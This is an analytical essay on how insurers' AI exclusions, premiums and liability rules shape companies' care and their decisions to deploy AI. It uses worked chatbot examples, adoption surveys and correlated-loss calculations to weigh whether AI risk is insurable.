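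Competition gives insurers a reason to use what they know. An insurer that knows the value of a chemist could offer the solvent chatbot company a $200,000 discount for hiring one. The company would be $50,000 better off after paying the chemist, and the insurer would keep $100,000, minus the cost of checking. A rival that charged everyone the same would lose the careful customers.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also like that a premium leaves the customer a choice. Suppose hiring a chemist would cost a company in a remote town $350,000 and prevent $300,000 of expected harm. A regulator who required every company to hire one would force it to spend the money anyway. An insurer would let it pay a higher premium instead.

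Their most important claim for AI may be that insurers teach companies about precautions. Product liability insurers review designs and warnings, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. Even a commercial buyer may not realise how much a simple precaution would save until an insurer prices it. In the example, the company knows that a chemist cuts the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent. Few real companies deploying AI could estimate how much a precaution reduces their risk, and an insurer that could do so would help even a company with plenty of assets. But AI insurers have little claims history of their own and often cannot see how their customers use AI.

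The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who coined the name "regulation thesis" for this view, think its supporters promise far too much. In their view, most of what supporters call regulation only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes. The solvent chatbot company, for example, hired a chemist when it had no insurance, stopped when it bought cover at a flat premium, and would hire one again for a discount. The discount would only restore the care it took before it was insured. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible is better understood as an absence of insurance than as a tool for making insured people careful.

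They also doubt that insurers can often make policyholders more careful than they would have been without cover. Trout lists failures that critics have documented: insurers underprice risk to win market share, fail to cooperate with each other, and encourage customers to tick boxes or hide information. An insurer may also become liable for safety services that it undertakes to provide.

Ben-Shahar and Logue mostly compare insurers with governments, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured companies with uninsured ones, so they are partly answering different questions. An insurer might easily understand a risk better than any government agency and still make a company no more careful than the threat of a lawsuit alone would.

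### When the net effect is positive

Trout makes the same comparison as the critics, and asks when insurance reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". This can happen only if something was already making companies less careful than they should be, because an insurer couldn't improve on the result if liability alone produced the right amount of care.

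In the textbook case, the $2 million company hires the chemist if its insurance is priced on verified risk, but not if it is uninsured. Trout adds other reasons why companies take too little care. They may be racing rivals for a market, or hoping that a competitor will pay for safety research they can copy. They may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Their managers may be overconfident, especially about rare events they have never experienced. An insurer that covers a whole industry has no stake in which of its customers wins the race, and can gain from research that no single company would fund.

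Whether insurers take this opportunity depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Policy size matters a great deal, because an inspection costs about the same whether the policy is large or small. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. By that standard the chatbot company's $10 million policy is small. For a business with only $500,000 of possible harm, a precaution that cut the risk by the same three percentage points would save the insurer $15,000 a year in expected claims, and a thorough audit could easily cost more than that.

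Trout expects insurance to help most where losses are catastrophic and fall on strangers, and much less where they are small or fall on a company's own customers. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution helped slightly at best and sometimes made pollution worse, whereas insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm.

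This counts against the broader claim that insurers will govern how ordinary businesses use AI. Trout's example of a small accident that harms a customer is a consumer who follows a model's faulty advice, which is also a typical worry for a company with a chatbot. The framework better supports insuring the developers of the most powerful models, which is where Trout applies it.

### What an exclusion changes

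An exclusion puts a company back in the first row of the table, at least for the excluded harm. The effect on how careful the company is depends on the cover it had before.

If a solvent company had silent cover at a flat premium, the exclusion raises the chemist's value to it from nothing to $300,000, so it hires one. For the $2 million company, the value rises from nothing to $60,000, which would justify a $50,000 filter that blocked the most dangerous questions, but not the chemist. The exclusion therefore gives poor companies less reason to take care than it gives rich ones.

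Shavell reached a similar result for a law that forbids liability insurance, which has the same effect on incentives. Such a ban tends to make people more careful if insurers cannot observe their care. If insurers can observe it, requiring everyone to buy full cover works better, because even people with few assets then have a reason to be careful.

The exclusions should therefore make solvent companies more careful than silent cover does, and about as careful as a well-priced AI policy would. A well-priced policy produces more care than an exclusion only in companies that could not pay for the harm themselves. As far as care is concerned, complaints that insurers are withdrawing without setting standards apply mainly to these companies.

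The effect also depends on the exclusion's wording. The chemist's value to the chatbot company changes under CG 40 47 but not under CG 40 48, which still covers the company when a customer is burned. An exclusion can change a company's behavior only if its managers know about it. A company that has not read its renewal papers will behave as if it were still covered until its insurer refuses a claim.

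### Whether to deploy at all

So far we have assumed that the company has already decided to run the chatbot. Economists treat that decision separately from how carefully the company runs it, because a careful company can still do too much of something dangerous.

With the chemist, the chatbot costs $250,000 a year in precautions and expected harm, so it is worth running only if it earns more than that. Without a chemist or insurance, the $2 million company expects to lose only $80,000, because it can't lose more than it has. If the chatbot earns $200,000, the owners come out $120,000 ahead on average, while the total expected harm is $400,000. An exclusion therefore does little to stop the company from deploying a chatbot that is expected to do more harm than it earns.

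A different company may be too cautious. Suppose a family owns a manufacturer worth $12 million, and the chatbot would earn it $300,000 a year. After paying for the chemist and allowing for expected harm, the family would gain $50,000 a year on average. But each year it would run a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million, most of what it owns, so it may reasonably decide not to deploy the chatbot. If an insurer takes that risk for $100,000 a year, the family is nearly certain to gain the $50,000 and goes ahead. An exclusion can therefore stop a useful deployment as well as a harmful one, and Shavell makes the same point about banning insurance.

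Mid-sized firms with concentrated ownership are probably the most likely to hold back. A large corporation can spread a $10 million loss over its whole business, and a start-up has little to lose.

Silent cover distorts a company's decision to use AI even more than it distorts how careful the company is. If the premium does not change when a company starts using AI, the insurer bears all the new risk, so even a chatbot that earns almost nothing looks worth running. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a crude premium based on company size and the scale of deployment would help, because companies that used AI more would pay more.

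That is true, but a crude premium can also deter a company whose chatbot is worth running. If the insurer charges $400,000 for any chatbot of this kind, it deters the company whose chatbot would earn $200,000. It also deters the family firm, whose chatbot would be worth running with a chemist, because having a chemist doesn't lower the premium.

### No liability, no incentive

A liability insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm for which nobody can successfully sue. Suppose victims of the chatbot can prove their case only a quarter of the time. The chemist then saves the solvent company, or its insurer, $75,000 a year in expected damages, so neither will hire one at a cost of $150,000. Victims would have to win at least half the time for the hire to make financial sense. Compulsory insurance would not help, because premiums would reflect expected claims rather than expected harm.

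An insurer may also get a better return from lawyers than from safety measures. If, for $40,000 a year, the chatbot company's lawyers could arrange its records so that victims win only 40 percent of the time, expected damages would fall from $400,000 to $160,000 with no change in the number of accidents. A chemist would then reduce expected damages by only another $120,000, so the insurer would have no reason to ask for one. Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, and says it has sometimes happened in cyber insurance. Trout's remedy is clearer and stricter liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about.

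Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because AI systems are so opaque that victims may be unable to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld (2026) replies in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that these scholars overlook the cost of insurance. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If companies also have to insure against the same injuries, they pass the cost on in higher prices, and the public pays twice for overlapping cover. Strict liability could then leave people worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost.

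The objection is serious for physical injuries but weaker for defamation or a client's financial losses, which victims seldom have their own insurance for. Much of the harm that AI does to third parties is of this second kind.

Ben-Shahar and Logue give a reason to prefer liability insurance even where other insurance covers the same harm. A manufacturer's liability insurer studies how the product is designed and tested. A health insurer usually doesn't know which products its customers use and does not charge them more for choosing dangerous ones. For example, the burned customer's health insurer will pay the hospital without checking whether the chatbot company employs a chemist.

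### Who pays the victims?

Abraham, in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, describes the law's attitude to liability insurance as ambivalent, partly because insurance makes a successful plaintiff more likely to be paid in full. Victims depend heavily on liability insurers, who made about $61 billion of the $65 billion in US tort payments in 1990, according to figures Shavell cites.

An exclusion makes little difference to the victims of a solvent company, which has to pay them itself. The victims of the $2 million company lose at least $8 million of their $10 million. They will probably lose more, because the exclusion usually also removes the insurer's duty to pay for the defence, so the company's legal bills come out of the same $2 million. Some victims may never sue, because a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has little reason to pursue a company with few assets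 and no cover.

Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of insurance or assets would protect these victims, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either rule may undesirably keep some companies with few assets out of the market. A $10 million asset requirement would shut out the $2 million company even if it hired the chemist and could easily afford the remaining $100,000 of expected harm.

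The law can also extend liability to a party with more money. Shavell finds that this reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and some control over what the company does. A large chemicals distributor that hires the $2 million company to run its chatbot might meet both conditions. If the distributor had to pay for the burns, it could require the chemist in its contract with the company.

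## Have the exclusions changed what companies do with AI?

American adoption of AI has so far sped up, although CSIS warned that it would "undoubtedly slow" if insurers excluded AI at the next renewals. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses, asking whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. The share that had was 17.3 percent in November 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect, and 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the increase came after early May, when the share was 19.8 percent and the exclusions were already spreading.

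Businesses' use of AI also slightly exceeded their own plans. Between December and May, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people and count different things, as *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) says that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but this figure describes the customers of Ramp, the business spending company that supplied the data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives and was funded by a British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford research programme.

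| Who collected the data, and from whom | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from a representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Ramp, from more than 85,000 US businesses | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues, from nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% (early 2026) |
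| The consultancy McKinsey, from 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) |

None of these figures separates companies that lost cover from companies that kept it. The total could also rise even if exclusions led companies to drop some uses of AI, because a shop that takes down its customer chatbot but still writes its advertisements with AI counts as a user before and after. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 percent of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Companies are most likely to defame a rival or copy someone's picture in their marketing, so that would be a good place to look for businesses that have cut back.

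No published study isolates the effect of the exclusions, though one seems feasible. Because policies renew throughout the year and states cleared the forms at different times, a researcher with a large broker's records could compare companies that had just received an exclusion with similar companies still waiting for renewal. Without such a study, the adoption figures show only that any reduction in AI use caused by the exclusions was smaller than the increase from everything else in 2026, including much better models.

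### The reasons companies give

Companies rarely cite insurance as an obstacle to using AI, but surveys have given them little chance to. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) describes the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who influence their organisation's insurance decisions. Asked "What challenges have you encountered/do you anticipate when implementing Gen AI", 36.5 percent chose a shortage of skilled staff and 34.2 percent chose problems with data. Insurance was not on the list, so anyone worried about it had to choose "Other".

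The survey included only people whose organisations already used generative AI, so it could not have found companies that had avoided it for lack of cover. It also took place in February 2025, almost a year before the ISO forms took effect.

A later survey by the broker Gallagher, published in February 2026, covered more than 1,200 businesses worldwide, according to Carrier Management (2026). About 63 percent had AI running in at least part of the business, up from 45 percent a year earlier. The five biggest obstacles were skills, technical limits, compliance and privacy, employees' trust, and ethics; a lack of insurance was not among them. Gallagher sells insurance, so it would have had reason to publicise any complaints from customers about a lack of cover. But most of those customers had probably not yet been through a renewal at which an insurer could add the new exclusions.

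By June, the exclusions had changed what some companies do with AI. That month, Gallagher reported that 94 percent of 1,000 US business owners worried that their insurance might not cover a particular event or loss (Recamara, 2026, *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist*). That figure applies to every sort of loss, from floods to lawsuits. On AI, Gallagher found that 89 percent were at least somewhat worried about its effect on their business, down from 93 percent, and that owners planned to keep investing in it.

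Professional risk managers seem calmer too. FERMA, the federation of European risk management associations, found that the share who feared uninsurable risks fell from 53 to 37 percent in two years (Rosanes, 2026, *Risk managers' insurability fears drop sharply, FERMA survey finds*). This is weak evidence about American AI exclusions in particular, but it is hard to reconcile with a general sense that insurers are shutting businesses down.

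The clearest sign that companies are holding back is in their use of AI agents. TechInformed reports that in a 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents called security and risk the main barrier to using agents more widely. Uninsured losses may be part of that worry, but a company that fears an agent will delete its customer records has good reason to hold back even if an insurer would pay for the damage.

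There is also little evidence that insurers have led companies to supervise AI better. TechInformed reports that, according to the broker Aon, insurers that cover directors and officers now pay closer attention to board oversight, model testing and controls on outside suppliers. This scrutiny may prompt a board to act before its next renewal. But fewer than half of the businesses in Gallagher's February survey had a formal framework for managing AI risk.

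### Why losing cover may change little

Many companies probably do not know what coverage they have lost, so they have no reason to act differently. Jeziorski (2026) writes in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that many risk managers assume their cyber and technology E&O policies will pay for an AI loss that involves data or professional services. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP helps underwriters assess AI risk, as saying that businesses have lost protection "unbeknownst to them". Recamara writes that most business owners had not heard of the ISO exclusions.

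These are impressions from people in or near the insurance trade. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Geneva Association, which asked firms, "Do any of your current insurance policies cover risks related to Gen AI?" More than 60 percent of firms with over 50 employees believed that theirs did. Many of them may have been right in February 2025, because policies that didn't mention AI could still cover it ("silent cover"). But firms may go on believing they are covered after they no longer are.

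Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that even a careful buyer can miss a gap, because insurers are narrowing cyber, E&O, directors and officers, and employment policies separately. A company may find AI covered in its cyber policy and not notice that its E&O policy now excludes it. Awareness does seem to be growing. By October, the broker WTW was reporting that clients had begun to question their cover for generative AI losses (Rosanes, 2026, *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*).

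Other companies have lost no cover yet. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Douglas) cites an estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI sits in such policies, known as silent cover. CSIS gives what appears to be the same figure, but for AI agents only, and attributes it to a July report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if insurers and their customers worry about silent cover.

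Large companies can often avoid an exclusion. Exclusions are negotiable, according to Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026), and a buyer who pays large premiums has more bargaining power. If the insurer won't change the exclusion, a large company can usually pay the claim itself.

Large companies, which can most easily do without the excluded cover, are also the heaviest users of AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged successive Census surveys and found that use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. Later figures may not be comparable, because the Census Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI after an executive order.

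If a lack of insurance effectively stopped companies from using AI, those that knew they had lost cover would hurry to replace it. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10 percent more for insurance that covered generative AI, a result Jia and colleagues themselves call surprisingly high. Neil Kessler, who runs the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, was much less hopeful in October 2026. According to Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, he thought it might take real losses to sell this cover because businesses recognised the risk but had limited insurance budgets. Businesses that keep using AI while putting off buying cover for it are not treating insurance as a condition of use.

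### When a customer asks for proof

A small supplier may have less choice. Before signing a contract, a hospital or bank often asks for a certificate of insurance, a short document from the supplier's broker that lists the supplier's policies and their limits. If the contract requires E&O cover that includes AI, a ten-person software firm with an AI exclusion has to buy separate cover, take AI out of its product, or lose the sale. The firm may be willing to bear the risk itself, but the customer won't accept that, because a firm of that size could never pay a large claim.

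This is the most plausible way an exclusion could stop a deployment, but it works only if customers check more than the standard certificate of insurance. The certificate shows that a supplier has general liability cover with, for example, a $1 million limit, but does not normally list the exclusions. A supplier whose policy gained CG 40 47 last month can hand over much the same certificate as last year. To find the exclusion, the customer has to ask for the endorsements or write AI cover into the contract.

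Nobody appears to have counted how many customers do this. Many who insist on liability insurance may never have thought about AI.

Between December and May, Census figures showed that AI use rose among businesses with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Insurance could explain the difference, but so could small firms having less money and fewer technical staff. The pattern had ended by October, when Willison's average for AI use among businesses with one to four employees was 23.3 percent, compared with fewer than 20 percent in May. That was slightly above the October figure for businesses with 10 to 19 employees.

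### One injury, followed up the supply chain

Deployers depend on insurance partly because they can recover little from the companies that supply their AI. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS, and typically give no warranty about how well the model will perform. Even large deployers often accept these terms, because only a few companies sell the most capable models.

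Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products. The shop rents the chatbot for $6,000 a year from a small software company, which pays an AI developer $50,000 a year to use its model. Both contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees. The customer breathes the resulting gas, suffers lasting lung damage, and wins $900,000 from the shop. The shop has $300,000 in assets and a commercial general liability (CGL) policy with a $1 million limit.

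If the policy is silent on AI, the insurer probably pays. It can then take over the shop's claim against the software company, but the cap applies to the insurer as well, so it recovers at most $6,000. The software company may try to pass that on to the developer. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer pays nothing and the shop goes bankrupt:

| Who bears the $900,000 | Policy silent on AI | Policy with CG 40 47 |
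|---|---|---|
| Developer and software company | Up to $6,000 | Up to $6,000 |
| Shop's insurer | At least $894,000 | Nothing |
| Shop | Nothing | $300,000 |
| Injured customer | Nothing | At least $594,000 |

The exclusion moves a third of the loss to the shop and nearly all the rest to the injured person, while the developer's share stays the same. The caps also help explain why insurers want the exclusion. Without it, an insurer that covers the shop takes on a risk that the developer and the software company have both refused to take on.

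The result would be different if the chatbot had copied a photographer's picture into an advertisement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover the cost of intellectual property claims against their customers. The customer here is the software company, so the shop benefits only if its contract with the software company passes the protection on. CSIS notes that these promises do not cover injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud.

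A cap in a contract does not bind people who never signed it, so the injured customer could also sue the software company or the developer directly. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI directly. Such claims are hard to win. Anat Lior, a law professor who also advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that AI makes it harder to prove that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and that the defendant's conduct caused it, which are two basic requirements of a negligence claim. Lior also describes a "many hands" problem, in which it is unclear who among the programmers, data trainers, distributors and users should be liable.

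In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, sued Workday instead of the employers that used its software to screen applicants. CSIS offers the case as a test of what happens when a deployer is sued instead of the model's developer, but it also shows that a claimant can sue the deployer's supplier and not the deployer.

### Who could have prevented it?

The developer could have prevented the injury most cheaply, because one change to the model protects the customers of every shop that uses it. Suppose the same bad advice hurts five people a year across a thousand such shops, causing $4.5 million of harm, and the developer could stop it for $100,000. Under its contracts, the developer would save at most $30,000 a year by doing so. Its liability to the shops therefore won't persuade it to make the change, though lawsuits from victims and the fear of losing business still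 may.

The software company could test the chatbot on questions about chemicals and block the dangerous answers, but its contracts give it the same small stake. The shop cannot alter the model and has no staff to read every reply, but it can limit the chatbot to prices and opening hours or send questions about chemicals to an employee. The customer, who may bear most of the loss, could do little except distrust the answer.

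*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether developers or operators should be liable for harm from AI errors. It finds that making the operator liable can be desirable only if this leads the operator to monitor the system. An exclusion doesn't change the shop's legal liability, but it makes the shop pay instead of its insurer. Similarly, then, an exclusion makes an injury less likely only if the owner notices the exclusion and restricts the chatbot.

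## Can insurers put a price on AI risk?

An insurer could reward the hardware shop for limiting its chatbot to prices and opening hours, but it would first have to estimate how much the limit reduces expected claims. The insurer's underwriter, who decides which risks to accept and at what price, needs to know how often losses occur, how large they are, whether different customers' losses are independent of each other, and how the customer uses AI.

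An insurer calculates its expected loss from how often claims occur and how large they are. The money it must hold for a bad year depends on how independent the claims are of one another. To charge careful shops less, it also needs to know how each shop uses its chatbot.

### How often, and how much?

Insurers have published almost nothing about their AI claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published loss history for any of the AI policies it studied. AIUC and another specialist, Armilla, had been selling AI policies for less than two years. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but keeps its loss figures private.

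Lawsuit counts are a common substitute for loss data. CSIS cites data from Testudo, which sells AI cover, showing that cumulative US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That is almost an elevenfold increase, but ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, so the starting number must have been small. A starting total of 20 lawsuits, for example, would have grown to about 216. The count also includes authors' copyright suits against OpenAI, which are of little use for estimating how often a shop's chatbot injures someone.

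To estimate how often claims occur, insurers also need to measure AI use, which has grown faster than the lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from insurers, brokers and AI developers, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about four and a half times each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by more than half each year, or about 80 percent over the two years. According to the report, the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. AIUC also has an interest in the result, because it relies on other companies' capital to pay claims and needs those companies to think the risk is manageable.

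Even if the fall is real, it makes pricing harder in one respect, because actuaries normally estimate next year's losses from past ones, and old claims are a poor guide when the rate halves every year. Trout and colleagues also report that the length of task an agent can complete alone was doubling roughly every four months, so a customer may be running a very different system by the time its policy renews.

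The largest losses seem to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast the discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented with recent wrongful death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. But the defendants in those suits are mainly AI developers, so the suits are weak evidence of what a claim against an ordinary deployer would cost.

Without data, insurers rely on judgement. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, asked its members to score four AI loss scenarios from one to five for plausibility and for size. Multiplying the two scores gave 10.7 out of 25 for professional indemnity, 9.8 for cyber and 4.6 for product recall. An insurer could use this ranking to decide which risks to examine first, but not to set a premium, because a "plausible" loss might happen once in 50 years or once in 5,000.

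### Nine tests of insurability

The insurance scholar Berliner proposed nine criteria for an insurable risk in a 1982 book. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025:

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, chance failures are hard to tell from built-in ones |
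| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Faulty AI-written code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate amount | Regulatory fines and misinformation can be costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Data are scarce, though there should be enough losses in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the buyer | Insurers struggle to verify how a business manages AI |
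| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty pushes up the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover consistent with society's values | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

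The Geneva Association graded each criterion as a minimal challenge, some challenge, or a violation of insurability under traditional models. All the violations are among the first five criteria, which are actuarial. In its summary of the report, the Geneva Association (2025) singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

CSIS bases much of its argument on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. It lists the three failures as maximum possible loss, information asymmetry and, wrongly, loss frequency. It also counts five other criteria under strain in one place and six at risk in another. The frequency error matters because CSIS wants a federal incident database partly to supply missing frequency data, a gap the Geneva Association expects to narrow anyway as losses accumulate. A database could still help insurers estimate the size of losses, and would probably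 make the frequency data available sooner.

Average loss has the weakest support of the three criteria the Geneva Association singles out. The Actuary's *Insights*, which applies the same criteria, expects the average loss to be significant but notes that there is little historical data to model it. People remember the expensive examples, but chatbots also make many trivial mistakes. Most of these would never reach an insurer, so the average claim will be larger than the average mistake.

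The case for information asymmetry is much stronger. Trout and colleagues point out that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses told the consultancy Deloitte that they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. These are different questions, since a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature policy on agents. Still, an underwriter who hasn't asked what a customer's AI does has no good basis for judging either its risk management or its governance of agents.

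Insurers may still be able to sell the insurance despite a "violation." The Geneva Association calls its grades subjective and urges insurers to try out products without waiting for perfect data. It also considers older, non-generative AI relatively insurable. An insurer can cap its loss on any one customer by writing a limit into the policy, such as $1 million, but it is harder to limit how many customers claim at once.

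### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with $1 million limits, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is about three claims, or $3 million (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 claims). The insurer would have more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500.

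Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and that claims arise only from a fault in it. The fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and when it does, every customer has a claim. The average payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

The premium has to reflect this, because the insurer needs capital to pay for the bad year and investors want a return for putting that capital at risk. If they want 5 percent a year, the two cases compare as follows:

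| | Independent claims | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly payout | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | $7 million to $13 million | Nothing |
| Bad year the insurer must prepare for | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the extra capital | $500,000 | About $50 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,500 | About $60,000 |

Few customers would pay $60,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. Selling more policies does not reduce the relative risk when customers are exposed to a shared fault, because the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average payout however many policies the insurer sells. If the policies were independent, selling 100,000 of them would reduce the standard deviation from about 31 percent of the average payout to 3 percent.

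Real portfolios will be somewhere in between. Suppose unrelated mistakes cause an average of eight claims a year, and a shared fault, again with a 1 percent chance each year, would hit 200 of the 1,000 customers. The average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer usually pays about $8 million, and once a century about $208 million. There is a 90 percent chance that the insurer would not see the shared fault in its first ten years, in which case it would appear from its own records to be overcharging.

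Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80 percent of the business market for access to AI models, according to figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Trout and colleagues cite. A March report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo warns that wider reliance on AI raises the potential for failures across many policies at once, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Gallagher Re arranges insurance for insurers and Testudo sells AI cover, so both gain if insurers worry about this, but the market's concentration does not depend on their motives.

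Market share probably overstates how correlated liability claims would be. Two customers of the same developer may run different versions of its model, with different instructions and filters. A fault that produces bad advice about cleaning products affects hardware shops but not law firms, and it leads to claims only where someone acts on the advice, suffers harm and sues. Trout and colleagues themselves think the risk of shared losses is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly as companies hand more important work to AI.

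Insurers could pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can pay the insurer when the measured wind speed reaches a set level. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has agreed on an equivalent trigger for AI. A model provider might have a long outage that leads to few claims, or keep its service running without interruption while the model gives thousands of customers bad advice. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start with a simpler measure, such as a cap on total payments for any one provider's failure.

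### Which losses do insurers name?

Leung and colleagues also tried to work out which AI risks insurers cover. They listed 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain, and compared them with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions on the market in May 2026. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations using public material, which AI models helped to find, and settled disagreements by discussion.

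Leung and colleagues found no public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they classed 243 (just over half) as expressly covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. These counts are a poor guide to the cover customers have, because they give a start-up's policy the same weight as a form that any US insurer can adopt. AIUC's policy contributes 44 covered threats, while ISO's three exclusion forms together contribute only three exclusions, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording directly captured. They also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, whatever the policy said. Leung and colleagues accept that their figure for cover is an upper limit.

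Eight products expressly cover hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, but no product covers the combined losses when a widely used model fails. Leung and colleagues therefore call hallucination insurable and treat dependence on a few models as the only new problem for insurance theory.

Losses from hallucinations can be either independent or shared. Leung and colleagues judge them to be independent, but their first example of a shared failure is a model change that causes hallucinations about a certain kind of question. An insurer that covers "hallucination" without a cap on related claims has covered both an isolated false answer at one shop and the same false answer at 1,000 shops.

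Insurers also don't necessarily cover what goes wrong most often. A companion paper matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes after a model is trained, but the paper found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products covered it. Insurers may prefer failures they can measure, or model drift may be underreported because slow decay inside a company rarely makes the news.

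All these named covers are small compared with the "silent" AI risk in policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent "as of March 2026". They give no calculation and cite a fact sheet by the broker Aon, which they consulted on 31 December 2025, according to their reference list, before the date they give for the figure.

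It is hard to see how anyone could have measured this percentage. Calculating it requires a total, and the same passage quotes the view that insurers' portfolio managers don't know how exposed they are because they have no data. "Exposure" could also mean policy limits, expected claims or the number of customers, and each would give a different share. The estimate is plausible as a statement that most AI risk was still in ordinary policies, but the number itself is best treated as an informed guess.

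### The case that a market will form

Kenneth Abraham, the critic of insurance as regulation, is more hopeful about AI cover. In 2026, he and Catherine Sharkey, another law professor, argued that policies with no mention of AI already pay some AI claims, that insurers can separate AI losses into manageable kinds, and that a market for AI cover will form.

The first point shows that insurers can handle such claims, but not that they can price them. An insurer learns something useful from paying such a claim only if it records that AI was involved, and an insurer that never asked about AI may not record that.

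The second point is the strongest. A white paper from the privacy consultancy Privcore sorts generative AI harms into four groups by the number of claims, their size and how correlated they are. According to the paper, the first two groups are very likely insurable, and cover for the third may be less affordable. Only the fourth, with many large claims that arrive together, may fail Berliner's criteria for insurability.

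Familiar claims also help with the size of losses. A defamatory statement does much the same damage whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it, so an insurer can start from what defamation claims already cost. Trout and colleagues make the same point about copied text, data breaches and bad financial advice. The insurer then mainly has to estimate how often the AI goes wrong. On this basis, the optimists and the pessimists are right about different losses:

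| Kind of loss | Can an insurer price it? |
|---|---|
| Errors by a model with one narrow task | Yes, if tests can measure how often it is wrong |
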